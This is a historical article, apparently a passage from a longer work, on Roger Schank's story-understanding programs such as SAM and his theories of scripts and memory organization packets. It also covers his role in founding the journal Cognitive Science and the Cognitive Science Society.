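# Roger Schank and the founding of the journal Cognitive Science and the Cognitive Science Society

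## Schank's work before the journal: programs that read stories

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American artificial intelligence researcher who helped found the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Cognitive science draws on several disciplines to study the mind, at first mainly artificial intelligence, psychology and linguistics. Accounts of the field usually credit Schank, Allan Collins, Eugene Charniak and Donald Norman with founding the journal, the Society or both.

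Schank came to cognitive science through computer programs that read short stories and answered questions about them. He held that writing a program that understands language is a way to study the human mind. His group at Yale University had one such program, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), running by June 1975. SAM is a fairly clear example of what he meant and how far he had got.

### Three disciplines around 1970

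Language was a side issue in artificial intelligence when Schank entered the field. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalled that the main topics at the Stanford laboratory when he arrived were theorem proving, game playing and vision. By his account, language became a serious topic only with Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1972, a program that took instructions in English about a world of toy blocks. At least part of his recollection fits Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence* (1970), written for the Defense Department's research agency. Their plan for MIT began with a programming language, PLANNER, and a project on computer vision.

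Noam Chomsky was the dominant figure in linguistics. His transformational grammar describes a language by formal rules for building and rearranging sentence structures. He wanted to explain competence, a speaker's knowledge of language, much of which he considered innate. His theory did not cover performance, his term for what people actually do when they talk and listen.

Experimental psychologists had by then largely dropped behaviourism, the doctrine that their science should deal only with observable behaviour, and had gone back to studying memory and language. But those who worked on language were testing whether Chomsky's grammar was psychologically real, and Schank found little in their results relevant to his own questions. His student Wendy Lehnert complained in *What Makes SAM Run?*, a 1975 conference paper, that memory experiments used very specific tasks that nobody encounters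 outside a psychological test.

Schank had been interested in language, thinking, and the simulation of thinking by computer since he was an undergraduate. In the preface to his 1980 paper, he explained why no discipline had room for all three. Linguists were not seriously interested in cognition, and psychologists were interested but did not accept that a computer program could embody a theory. Computer science was young, and computer scientists distrusted the "mushiness" of artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence researchers often cared more about machines than about people.

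He wrote this in the journal he had helped to found, so he had some reason to exaggerate the gap. His own references include earlier work that partly filled it. Ross Quillian had modelled memory as a network of linked concepts in 1966, and Kenneth Colby and Robert Abelson had both been building computer models of people's beliefs. The main thing missing seems to have been an academic home for such work.

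### From Texas to Yale

Schank received his doctorate in linguistics from the University of Texas in 1969, with a thesis on representing meaning for computers. He then moved to Stanford, where in 1972 he began designing MARGIE with three younger colleagues, Charles Rieger, Christopher Riesbeck and Neil Goldman. The program analysed English sentences, drew inferences from them and produced English output.

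In the summer of 1974 Schank left for Yale. According to Lehnert's memoir of the group, *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, he went because he wanted to work on models of human memory with Abelson, a well-known social psychologist. Schank later wrote that at Stanford he had come to think a program could not follow a conversation without a stock of beliefs about how people behave, and he saw this as essentially the problem Abelson had been working on since the 1960s. Within a few months the two were collaborating, and Schank was supporting a group of graduate students. Lehnert, who had arrived that summer from a mathematics department, was soon writing code for a program that read stories.

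### Writing down what a sentence means

The group's basic tool was conceptual dependency, Schank's scheme for writing down the meaning of a sentence independently of its language. It began as an idea about translation. Schank thought that people translate easily between two languages and in a sense think in neither, so the mind must hold meanings in some language-free form.

Lehnert illustrates the difficulty with two sentences, "John gave Mary a book" and "John gave Mary a kiss." They have the same grammar and the same verb, but any English speaker knows that they describe quite different events. A program that relied on the form of the sentence would treat the kiss, like the book, as a possession that passed from John to Mary.

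Conceptual dependency avoids this by replacing verbs with a small set of primitive acts. Lytinen (1992), in *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants*, lists eleven and notes that the set varied a little over the years. One is ATRANS, the transfer of ownership, possession or control. In the diagram for the book sentence, John is the actor, ATRANS is the act, the book is the object, and two more arrows show that the book goes from John to Mary. John therefore appears twice, as the actor and as the person who had the book, although the sentence mentions him once. The kiss cannot be an ATRANS, because nothing changes hands. It fits most naturally under MOVE on Lytinen's list, the movement of a body part.

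Lytinen describes two assumptions behind the scheme. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same representation, whatever their wording, and the representation should make explicit what the sentence only implies. The teaching slides *Conceptual Dependency Theory* illustrate the first assumption with sentences including "John gave Mary a book", "Mary was given a book by John" and "Mary received a book from John". A shared representation simplifies inference, because a programmer can write the rule "after an ATRANS the receiver has the object" once and apply it to giving, receiving, buying and selling.

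Schank came to primitives while trying to fix a problem in his early diagrams, which were English words joined by arrows. In these diagrams, "I want money" became "I want money to go to me", with the money as the actor. This looked wrong because somebody has to hand the money over, so Schank and his students made an unknown person the actor and then needed a name for what this person does. They called it "trans" and found that it also captured what "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" have in common.

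He acknowledged that the group cared more about whether the set was usable than whether it was ultimately correct. The caution was wise. In 1992 Lytinen wrote that no one seemed to take seriously the idea that so few elements underlie all natural languages. The practice of building representations around the inferences they support lasted much longer.

### From sentences to scripts

Once a program had to supply what a sentence leaves out, it was hard to say where it should stop. In one of Schank's examples, a person who is offered a piece of chocolate replies that he has just had an ice cream cone. People understand this as a refusal, but to reach the same conclusion a program must infer that taking the chocolate would let him eat it, that eating it would satisfy him, and that the ice cream has already done so.

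Schank represented whole stories as causal chains, in which an act results in a state and that state enables the next act. But a program that builds such chains has to find the right links. Rieger's inference program, MEMORY, applied its rules to each new sentence without any particular aim, and the number of possible inferences exploded. Lytinen illustrates the problem with a two-sentence story in which John picks up the menu and decides on the fish. People pick things up to read them, to swat flies with them or to find a fork underneath, but MEMORY could not determine that reading is by far the most likely reason to pick up a menu in a restaurant.

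The answer was the script, a stored sequence of the events expected in a familiar situation. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the idea together with SAM, so it belongs to both men. It also had a close relative in the "frame" that Marvin Minsky had recently proposed as a general structure for knowledge about situations, and Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, presented scripts as his own group's version of frames. A script has roles, in this case customer, waitress, chef and cashier, and it takes the point of view of one of them. His sketch of a restaurant visit, seen by the customer, has four scenes:

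| Scene | What the customer does |
|---|---|
| Entering | goes in (PTRANS), finds a table (MBUILD), goes to it (PTRANS), sits down (MOVE) |
| Ordering | receives a menu (ATRANS), looks at it (ATTEND), decides (MBUILD), tells the waitress (MTRANS) |
| Eating | receives the food (ATRANS), eats it (INGEST) |
| Exiting | asks for the check (MTRANS), tips the waitress (ATRANS), goes to the cashier (PTRANS), pays (ATRANS), goes out (PTRANS) |

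The words in capitals are again primitive acts. PTRANS means changing location, MTRANS means passing on information, MBUILD means forming a thought, and ATTEND means turning the eyes or ears to something. Restaurants vary, so the script branches. Cafeteria customers pick up their food without ordering, and some people pay at the table. Only eating and paying are fixed, and Schank took these two acts to define the situation. A script also needs conditions for calling it up. The word "restaurant" is usually enough, but not in a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant.

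Schank pointed to the use of "the" as a sign that readers rely on something like a script. After "John went into the restaurant", a writer can refer to "the waitress" without having mentioned one before, because the restaurant script already includes a waitress.

### SAM reads a story

Lehnert's 1975 paper includes a story of eight short sentences that SAM processed. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table and John orders lobster. He is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. Any reader assumes that John ate, although none of the sentences describe him eating.

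SAM first ran each sentence through an analyser that turned it into a conceptual dependency structure. "The hostess gave John a menu" became an ATRANS of the menu from the hostess to John. A second component, the script applier, then matched each structure to an event in the restaurant script. Where the story skipped events, the applier added them from the script. No sentence describes John reading the menu, eating the lobster or paying, but the finished representation included these events, linked with the others in a single causal chain.

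SAM used this chain to answer questions about the story. It could say that John ate lobster and that he paid the bill, though the story doesn't mention a bill. When asked what happened when the hostess gave John the menu, SAM found that event in the chain and reported what followed, up to the next event mentioned in the story. It answered that John read the menu, and the waiter saw him at the table and went over.

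When asked "Did the waiter give John a menu?", SAM replied that the hostess did, which is more helpful than a correct but bare "no". Lehnert's rule for choosing such answers was to prefer variation over expectation. The script always has the customer receive a menu, but who hands it over can vary, so that must be what the questioner wants to know. Lehnert compared this with a purely logical method, which would need the facts that a diner gets a menu once, that one person brings it, and that the hostess and the waiter are different people, and would still produce only the "no".

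SAM answered "why" questions using a small hierarchy of goals with eating at the top. Going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving were on the level below, and minor steps such as getting a menu were lower still. To explain an act, the program looked for the next goal on the level above or, if there was none, the next one on the same level. For example, John went to the restaurant so that he could eat. Paying came after eating, so he paid in order to leave.

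Lehnert acknowledged at the time that other questions were out of reach. Nothing in the script could explain why John ordered a hamburger and not something else. The group also could not say how a program should recognise that smoke from a restaurant wall is alarming but smoke from the open barbecue pit of a steak house is not.

Lehnert recalls in a memoir that Schank insisted on having SAM running in time for a conference at MIT in June 1975, so that he could present a working system, and that the students cut corners to manage it. SAM had one script. Its vocabulary was limited to the words needed for its two or three stories, and nobody had tried its question-answering rules on questions other than the ones presented. It represented lobsters and hamburgers merely as food. The students also worded the stories to fit what the script and the sentence analyser could handle. Outsiders often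 dismissed the program as ad hoc. Lehnert concedes that, without a theory behind it, the same performance could have come from a simple lookup table. The answers alone were therefore no evidence of understanding, and any value SAM had lay in how it produced them.

More scripts would have helped only partly. The psychologist Gordon Bower and two colleagues (1979), summarising the theory, estimated that a person acquires hundreds of them, from riding a bus to visiting a dentist. Richard Cullingford, another of the Yale students, built a much fuller version of SAM for his doctorate. But in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson accepted that nobody could write a script for every possible story, and that people must have more general ways of working out what others are trying to do.

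*Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (Schank and Abelson, 1977) treats making sense of the world as a problem that people and machines share, and the group took the same view when it drew conclusions about people from SAM. Lehnert argued that the program had shown the power of episodic memory, which stores knowledge as remembered sequences of events, and that building a model forces researchers to identify the memory processes people use all the time. SAM did show that such a memory can support a few sensible answers, but it could not show whether human memory works that way.

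## The founding of the journal and the Society, 1977–1980

In May 1976, *The FINITE STRING*, the newsletter of the *American Journal of Computational Linguistics*, carried an item called "New Journal: Cognitive Science" (Volume 13, Number 3). The issue's contents list gives the names Eugene Charniak, Allan Collins and Roger C. Schank with the item.

Charniak, like Schank, was an artificial intelligence researcher who worked on language. He and Yorick Wilks edited a textbook, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Comprehension*, and the heading of a review by Stuart Shapiro (1978) lists Charniak at the Institute for Semantic and Cognitive Studies in Geneva. Collins was a psychologist at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research and development company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He led some of the earliest work on computer tutors that adapt to the student, according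 to Northwestern University's obituary, *In Memoriam* (2026). Schank complained that psychologists would not accept a program as a theory, but Collins was an exception. In 1969 he published a paper on memory with Ross Quillian, whose network model of memory was a computer program.

### The journal's date, subtitle and founders

The journal almost certainly began publication in 1977. The bibliography page dblp's *Cognitive Science, Volume 1, 1977* dates the first issue to January of that year. A French library catalogue record, Sudoc's *Cognitive science*, also starts the run in 1977 and lists the publisher as Ablex, of Norwood, New Jersey. The Society's own history, on the Cognitive Science Society's *About* page, gives 1976. This may be because the founders announced the journal that year and presumably had most of the first issue in hand by the end of it.

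The journal's subtitle was "A multidisciplinary journal of artificial intelligence, psychology, and language". Using "language" instead of "linguistics" left room for people who, like Schank, worked on language outside linguistics departments. There seems to be no record of who chose the word, but it would have suited Schank, who was openly at odds with Chomsky's school. Lehnert describes a public debate between Schank and Chomsky at Tufts University in 1978 as having no common ground and no resolution.

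Accounts differ on whether Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, also helped to found the journal. The psychologist Dedre Gentner has given both versions. In *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, Gentner (2010) named Schank, Charniak and Collins as the journal's founders and mentioned Norman only in connection with the Society, two years later. In *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, Gentner (2019) listed Norman as a founder of the journal along with the other three. That article also includes a message in which Norman says he "helped start" the Society, the journal and his university's cognitive science department.

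The 2010 version has better support. The 1976 contents list does not include Norman's name. Norman's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists editorial posts at a dozen journals and book series, some going back to 1969, but his first post at *Cognitive Science* is the editorship, from 1981 to 1984. *Donald Norman, PhD*, a profile by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies, likewise describes him as one of the Society's founders and a former editor of the journal. He may well have encouraged or advised the three men in 1976, and "helped start" could cover that.

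### Collins's editorial and the first issue

Collins wrote "Why Cognitive Science", the two-page editorial that opened the first issue, and Gentner quotes its main passages. Collins defined the field by its problems and tools. The problems he considered most immediate were knowledge representation (the explicit form in which a program or a theory of the mind stores knowledge), language understanding, image understanding, question answering, inference, learning, problem solving and planning. SAM had touched on about half of these within its one restaurant script.

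The tools came in two groups. Collins first listed ways of studying how people think, such as discourse analysis, the experimental methods of cognitive psychology, and protocol analysis, in which researchers study a record of someone thinking aloud while solving a problem. The second group consisted of formalisms for stating theories, and nearly all of these came from artificial intelligence:

- Means-ends analysis compares the present situation with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference.
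- Discrimination nets sort things into categories through a series of tests.
- Semantic nets store knowledge as linked concepts, as Quillian's model did.
- Goal-oriented languages, such as MIT's PLANNER, let a programmer state what to achieve and leave part of the method to the machine.
- Production systems are collections of if-then rules.
- ATN grammars (augmented transition networks) analyse a sentence by moving through a network of states as the words come in.
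- Frames are Minsky's more general counterpart to scripts.

The list ends with "etc." and does not include scripts or conceptual dependency by name, so Collins was evidently not writing a manifesto for Schank's methods. The definition also did not restrict contributors to one discipline or doctrine. A linguist, a programmer or an experimental psychologist could publish in the journal if they worked on one of the problems with tools that the others could follow.

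Collins wanted the journal to publish new kinds of analysis of ideas about "cognitive representation and processing". He wrote of a paradigm shift in the study of cognition, made possible by a synthesis of artificial intelligence, psychology and linguistics.

The rest of the issue, as dblp lists it, consisted of four articles:

| Authors | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Collins | Why Cognitive Science | 2 |
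| Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd | An Overview of KRL, a Knowledge Representation Language | 44 |
| Wendy Lehnert | Human and Computational Question Answering | 27 |
| Andrew Ortony and Richard Anderson | Definite Descriptions and Semantic Memory | 10 |
| Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert | Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge | 40 |

KRL was a language for writing down a program's knowledge in units much like Minsky's frames. Winograd had written SHRDLU, the blocks-world program, and Papert had planned MIT's research with Minsky. Lehnert was Schank's student and wrote about the subject she had worked on with SAM. Ortony was close to Collins, whom he had met in 1973. The two had recently helped set up the Center for the Study of Reading, a joint venture of the University of Illinois and Collins's company. So at least two of the four articles came from people the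 founders already worked with, as is fairly common in a new journal.

Gentner points out that all four articles centred on knowledge representation and the processes that use it. Two run to 40 pages or more. In their chapter *Cognitive Science*, on the field's mix of disciplines, Schunn, Crowley and Okada argue that the journal helped interdisciplinary work by publishing a small number of long articles, because authors need space to explain their methods to people trained in other disciplines.

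Schank's first article in the journal, "Rules and Topics in Conversation", came out in October 1977, in the same issue as one by Charniak on representing common-sense knowledge about painting. By then the journal had also published an article Herbert Simon co-wrote on problem solving in thermodynamics and one Stephen Kosslyn co-wrote on a computer simulation of visual imagery. Schank and Lehnert, of the Yale group, wrote two of the fourteen research articles in the first volume.

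### The name and the Sloan report

The founders did not invent the term "cognitive science". Christopher Longuet-Higgins used it in 1973 in comments on the Lighthill Report, a critical review of artificial intelligence research in Britain. Fred Shapiro (2022) pointed to this use in *Antedating of "Cognitive Science"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The *Oxford English Dictionary* had dated the term to 1975.

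Robert Abelson, Schank's collaborator at Yale, recalled discussions of other possible names in an address to the Society's third annual conference at Berkeley in August 1981, which the Cognitive Science Society (1981) printed in its proceedings. He had never liked "cognitive science", but he thought the alternatives were worse, calling names such as "epistology" and "representonomy" "abominations". The first seems to build on the Greek word for knowledge and the second on "representation". Abelson did not say who had proposed them, or whether the discussions were about the journal, the Society or the field as a whole. They might even have been about teaching at Yale, where he and Schank set up a cognitive science programme.

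Abelson thought the name they chose joined two impulses that could easily conflict. One was to study thought, with all its untidy content, and the other was to be exact and principled, as a science should be. He added that the conflict went far deeper than the name.

In 1978 a committee reported on the state of the field to advisers of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity. Gentner attributes the report to the psychologist George Miller and two colleagues. The committee held that the field arose from a common research objective, which was to discover the mind's capacities for representation and computation and how the brain realises them. Its diagram linked psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. It showed strong connections between psychology and each of the other disciplines, and among artificial intelligence, linguistics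 and neuroscience.

The Sloan committee defined the field more broadly than Collins's editorial had. Collins had named three disciplines and taken most of his formal tools from artificial intelligence, while the committee included the study of the brain and gave psychology the most connections to other disciplines. Gentner notes that the report was controversial at the time and recalls that psychology was not the main discipline when the Society began. Her recollection need not contradict the committee's diagram, which shows connections between disciplines, not the number of people working in each. The Sloan Foundation later also gave money to the new institutions and paid part of the cost of the 1981 conference.

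### The Society and the La Jolla conference

Collins, Schank and Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society as a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts in 1979. The Society says its organising committee consisted of these three and "a number of other scholars", whom it does not name, from psychology, linguistics, computer science and philosophy. Collins was the only one of the three who worked in Massachusetts, so he or someone near him probably handled the legal work.

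Norman had trained as an electrical engineer before taking a doctorate in mathematical psychology. He spent 1962 to 1966 at Harvard, where he held a fellowship at the Center for Cognitive Studies. In Gentner's account, which follows Miller's own history, the Center was where young psychologists met Chomsky, the psychologist Jerome Bruner and the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and learned to talk about the mind again after behaviourism. By 1979 Norman had been directing a cognitive science programme at San Diego for two years.

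The conference now counted as the Society's first took place on his campus from 13 to 16 August 1979. UC San Diego's *Media Advisory* (1979), a press notice issued eleven days before the opening, called it the La Jolla Conference on Cognitive Science. According to the notice, scholars from psychology, anthropology, sociology, the computer sciences and medicine would discuss how people learn and whether machines can be taught to think. The notice does not mention a Society, but the university's cognitive science department now calls the conference the Society's founding meeting in its *Department History*. The two descriptions are compatible if the organisers were still setting up the Society that summer. By 1981 the Society was calling its Berkeley meeting the third annual conference, so it had adopted La Jolla as the first.

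The notice does not name the organisers either. Since Norman ran the local programme, he was probably one of them.

Gentner lists six plenary talks:

| Title | Speaker |
|---|---|
| The knowledge level and the symbolic level | Allen Newell |
| Language and memory | Roger Schank |
| Intention and action | John Searle |
| What does it mean to understand language? | Terry Winograd |
| 12 issues for Cognitive Science | Donald Norman |
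| Cognitive Science: The newest science of artificial phenomena | Herbert Simon |

Newell and Simon, the senior figures on the programme, had been simulating human problem solving on computers since the mid-1950s. Searle was a philosopher. According to Gentner, the first four talks concentrated heavily on knowledge representation, though this is less obvious for Searle's, at least from its title.

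The symposia drew on more disciplines. One on belief systems included the belief modellers Abelson and Colby and several anthropologists, among them Edwin Hutchins and Naomi Quinn. Collins took part in another, on education, whose speakers included the psychologist John Anderson and Ira Goldstein, who had written for the journal's first issue.

The journal and the Society began separately, with overlapping founders. In 1980 the journal passed to the Society and became its official publication. This gave the journal a body of subscribers because, as Schunn and colleagues note, members now received it as part of their dues.

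Collins was the Society's first chair, followed by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and the linguist Charles Fillmore. Norman was secretary-treasurer from 1979 to 1982, took over the journal in 1981, and chaired the Society in 1982–83. Schank held none of these posts, but he remained active in the Society and had a paper on memory and learning in the 1981 proceedings.

### Schank's share of the credit

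Some tributes credit Schank alone with founding the Society. Northwestern Engineering's 2023 obituary, *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, says that he "cofounded" the journal in 1977 and "founded" the Society in 1979. A biography in the University of Pittsburgh's *Hall of Fame* makes the same distinction. The match suggests that both writers used the same stock biography, so the two accounts should probably not count as independent evidence.

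The Society's history and both of Gentner's articles contradict these accounts by naming Collins and Norman alongside Schank. Northwestern University's accounts are also inconsistent, since its obituary of Collins calls him a co-founder of the Society. Schank is correctly described as a co-founder of both the journal and the Society.

Schank's own contribution as a co-founder is much harder to establish. His name is on the 1976 announcement and on the incorporation of the Society, his student appeared in the first issue, and he gave a plenary talk at La Jolla. But the record does not show who first had the idea of a journal, who found the publisher, who recruited the authors or who persuaded the others that a society was worth having. Neither Schank nor Charniak appears to have published an account of how the journal began.

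Schank does not mention founding a journal or a society in *Information Is Surprises* (1996), a chapter about his career. He discusses scripts, his later theories of memory, his quarrel with Chomsky and his plans for schools, and he calls the theory of memory probably his most interesting invention. Perhaps he cared more about his theories than about institutions, or perhaps he felt the story of the founding was not his alone to tell.

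The chapter hints at a possible motive. In it, Schank objects to Chomsky's influence on psychologists. Chomsky was a founding member of the editorial board of *Cognitive Psychology*, an existing journal, and a new journal would have given Schank somewhere to publish outside that influence. But Schank does not make this connection himself, and Norman's membership of the same board from 1969 to 1982 apparently did not keep him away from the new field.

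### What the founders wanted

The best first-hand evidence of the founders' aims comes from messages that Norman and Collins sent to Gentner in August 2019. Rafael Núñez and colleagues had just argued in an article that cognitive science was meant to develop a cohesive subject matter and integrated theories, and that it had failed to do so. Gentner sent both men the article and asked whether the founders had that goal.

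Norman stressed that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, or even an agreed definition of the word. No discipline has one, he wrote, citing physics, chemistry and biology among other examples. Cognitive science ranges from the biology of the brain to decision making, belief systems and the effect of culture on language, and he could not imagine one theory uniting such different levels.

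Collins replied that he had not thought about the question, and doubted that "Roger or Don" had either. He said the founders had simply seen that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues, and that a journal about the theoretical interactions between them would be good.

These are recollections from four decades later, and both men were answering a charge that their field had failed. Collins sounded more ambitious in his 1977 editorial, where he wrote of a paradigm shift and a synthesis of three disciplines. But he presented the synthesis as already under way, and he defined the field by a list of problems and tools rather than by a theory everyone should come to share, so the editorial fits his later answer reasonably well. The Sloan committee went further towards unity by naming a common objective, but that does not require a common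 theory either.

Collins was guessing about Schank, and he seems to have guessed wrong about Norman, who remembered holding a firm view. Gentner asked only Collins and Norman, although Schank was still alive. The best source for Schank's view of the new field's purpose is what he wrote at the time, beginning with his La Jolla talk.

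## Schank's argument that artificial intelligence is a study of the human mind

Schank published his La Jolla talk, "Language and Memory", in the Society's journal in 1980, after Norman had helped him edit an earlier version. The first part traces ten years of work on representing meaning, and the longer second part proposes a new theory of memory. Schank also makes two claims about artificial intelligence: that a computer program can be a theory of how the mind works and, in the last pages, that anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine has to model people. His programs served both as theories of the mind and as attempts to build intelligent machines, but one claim can be true without the other.

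Many of his colleagues already used programs as theories. Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert, in their article for the journal's first issue, *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, described the field's main method as using computers to build precise models of cognitive theories. But they wanted to understand intelligence whatever its physical form, which allowed for machines that do not work like people, a possibility Schank was much less willing to accept.

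### From translation to memory

Schank's argument starts from the idea behind conceptual dependency, which is that people translate easily, so the mind must hold meaning in a language-free form. He assumed that people think in this form, so he wanted his notation to be psychologically correct as well as useful to a programmer. This assumption is probably the weakest step in the argument. Easy translation suggests that two sentences can lead to the same thought, but it does not show that thoughts have a single notation, or that everyone uses the same one.

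Schank's next claim, that understanding a sentence involves adding what it leaves out, is much stronger. "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" have the same grammar. A reader has to know something about noses and parks to see that the nose is what the speaker hit and the park is where it happened.

The case of the man who is offered chocolate and replies that he has just had an ice cream cone shows how much knowledge a reader may need. To take his reply as a refusal, a program has to make roughly these inferences:

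1. The question offers a transfer of chocolate. Someone who receives an object can do what people usually do with it, and people eat chocolate.
2. Eating leads to a state, such as feeling full or content. The question therefore amounts to asking whether he wants to reach that state.
3. The reply also describes eating, which leads to the same state, so he is already in it.
4. People do not usually want help in reaching a state they are already in, so he means no.

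Schank wrote the structure behind the question as a chain that starts with wanting and leads to transfer, then eating, then satisfaction. He spelled out the first three inferences and left the fourth implicit. All four depend on knowledge about food and people, which no grammar of English contains. He concluded that his work had gone beyond linguistics and needed a memory full of facts about the world.

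In another of Schank's examples, a man who is furious with his wife asks a friend for a knife. The friend refuses, and the man begins, "I think I ought to". From grammar alone, a listener could predict only that a verb is coming. But a listener also expects something violent, wonders whether the man is talking so that someone will stop him, and considers what kind of person he is.

Schank argued less directly for the last step, that a running program can embody a theory of how people do this. His best evidence was his own experience with MARGIE, the Stanford program that drew inferences from English sentences. Having to specify exact algorithms changed the group's views on analysing sentences, producing them and drawing inferences. Writing a program forces its author to be explicit, but a working program shows only that its method is sufficient for the inputs it has handled. People may use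 a different method.

By 1980 Schank accepted that evidence about people could refute such a theory. He wrote that if psychologists found that people confuse two things in memory, this would count against any theory in which memory handles them entirely separately. Three psychologists had just found such a confusion.

### What readers of scripted stories remember

In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) reported seven experiments on whether people have scripts and use them in reading. They first asked students to list about 20 actions in a familiar activity. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal together gave 730 actions, and only four were listed by just one student, so people evidently agree on what happens in a restaurant.

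For the memory experiments, the researchers wrote three short stories for each of nine scripts. The script for visiting a health professional, for example, had a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor version. Each story was about eight lines long and left out many routine actions, and the versions differed in which actions they mentioned. Every student read 18 stories, with one version of some scripts and two or three of others.

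In one experiment, 18 students spent 20 minutes on another task and then wrote down each story as accurately as they could. In another, 45 students rated sentences about half an hour after reading, from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). The students often remembered actions that belonged to the script but not to the story:

| Versions of the script read | Unstated actions, as a share of all actions recalled | Average rating of unstated actions |
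|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 3.91 |
| Two | 31% | 4.62 |
| Three | 28% | 4.81 |

For comparison, sentences the students had read averaged about 5.5, and false sentences that did not come from the script averaged about 1.8. So readers fill gaps from general knowledge, as SAM did. But they still remembered the text, recalling roughly two to four times as many stated actions as unstated ones.

Two further experiments gave more mixed support. In one, twelve students studied lists of actions with a few out of order. When they reconstructed the lists, they moved the misplaced actions almost halfway back to their usual positions. In the other, reading times fitted poorly with the idea that each action prepares a reader for the ones that follow. Readers took 2.60 seconds to read a sentence when it followed the action just before it in the script, 2.73 seconds when it followed the action two steps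 earlier, and 2.68 seconds for three steps earlier.

Other researchers found the same false memories, according to *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*. By 1985 Abbott, Black and Smith were treating the existence of scripts as established and studying how memory represents them (*The Representation of Scripts in Memory*).

The awkward result for Schank was that reading a story about a dentist made students more likely to misremember a similar story about a doctor. Bower and colleagues considered a "full copy" model, in which a reader copies the whole script for each story and fills in every gap, much as SAM did. But they could find no natural way for separate copies to interfere with one another.

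They preferred a "partial copy" model, in which the reader stores only the sentences of the story but activates general actions, such as checking in with a receptionist, in a shared script. The dentist story and the doctor story activate the same general actions, so once the details fade, the reader knows that an action seems familiar but not which story it came from.

### Memory organization packets

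A shared script for visits to health professionals would explain the confusion, but Schank immediately saw that it was too general, because he had always thought of scripts as rooted in particular experiences. He also saw no obvious limit to how general scripts could become, since a person might confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's. He admitted that artificial intelligence researchers had missed the problem because their programs hardly remembered anything.

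Schank's solution was to stop treating the dentist script as a single item in memory. He proposed that people assemble it when they need it from memory organization packets, or MOPs. A MOP contains what similar experiences have in common, which people use to predict what will happen next. A visit to the doctor draws on at least five MOPs. The waiting room belongs to the MOP for visits to professional offices and the bill to the MOP for contracts, so only the part with the doctor is specific to doctors.

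Schank illustrated this with a patient who reads a copy of *Newsweek* with holes in all the pictures while waiting for the dentist. The dentist then pokes him in the eye with the drill, the patient yells, and the dentist does not charge him. After a while his memory of the magazine joins his memories of other waiting rooms, and he may forget whose waiting room it was. He is more likely to remember that the drill belonged to a dentist, because he stores that part of the visit with what he knows about dental treatment.

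The theory also covered reminding, which scripts had not explained. At Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant, customers paid before they ate. Another restaurant with the same rule would remind a customer of Legal Seafood, because memory stores the first visit at the point where it departed from the usual order of events. Schank inferred that people use the same structures to understand events and to store them.

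MOPs explain the confusion between doctors and dentists better than scripts do, and Schank had changed his theory because of an experiment, as a scientist should. But he devised MOPs after seeing the result, and he reported neither a program that used them nor a new experiment. He also left some doubt about which structures count as MOPs. Because so many MOPs overlap at different levels, it is hard to say which confusions the theory would rule out.

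### Intuitions and ad hoc programs

By his own account, Schank had at first relied on intuition for psychological evidence. He had no training in running experiments, and he learned little about meaning from the ones psychologists were doing. Relying on intuition is a serious weakness in a theory about everyone's mind. In 1980 he replied that psychologists had begun to test his ideas, and that researchers who claimed to model the mind would have to revise their programs in light of the results. He had just done so himself, though his examples of reminding still came from everyday observation.

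Critics also called the programs ad hoc, meaning that they worked only on the examples their authors had built them for. The linguists Elan Dresher and Norbert Hornstein complained that Schank had no principled way of getting from a sentence to its representation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and prominent critic of artificial intelligence, suspected that the scheme was just a collection of rules of thumb for certain sentences.

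Schank (1978) answered criticism of his method in *What Makes Something "Ad Hoc"*, a talk he gave at the University of Illinois in late July (dblp, *TINLAP 1978*). He admitted that he did not know whether his method could represent every sentence, but said that Chomsky's followers did not know this about theirs either. He also accepted that it might all be rules of thumb. If people do not play chess the way they answer questions, he argued, an accurate theory of the mind would itself be a collection of special solutions.

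Schank denied that his theories were ad hoc. His group would build a program that handled a few examples, then tear it apart and build a bigger one, and he argued that ad hoc parts could not survive this process. Conceptual dependency had survived ten years and perhaps a hundred programs.

This is a fair point, but all those programs came from his own group, whose members shared his assumptions. The same paper shows how hard it was to tell whether a change to the theory was progress or just a patch. Conceptual dependency could not adequately represent a newspaper headline about support for a land claim by the Catawba Indians, so Schank added acts for authorising, ordering, petitioning and disputing. He compared his primitives to chemical elements, whose number chemists did not know in advance.

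A better test was whether a program could handle texts its authors had not prepared. FRUMP, a faster successor to SAM, skimmed news stories for the gist. Schank (1991) recalled in *Where's the AI?* that it succeeded on about 75 per cent of the stories in roughly fifty subject areas. SAM had handled only two or three stories. But when a branch of the Defense Department wanted to use FRUMP, the group spent a year adding knowledge to it and made it only slightly more reliable.

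### Chomsky, neats and scruffies

Schank reported that Chomsky told him a complete language program would be no more interesting than the work of sixteenth-century clockmakers. On this view, even a program that talked like a person would add nothing to the science of language. The remark fits Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of language, and performance, what people do with it. In *History and core themes*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe Schank's programs as an alternative to Chomsky's separation of syntax from meaning.

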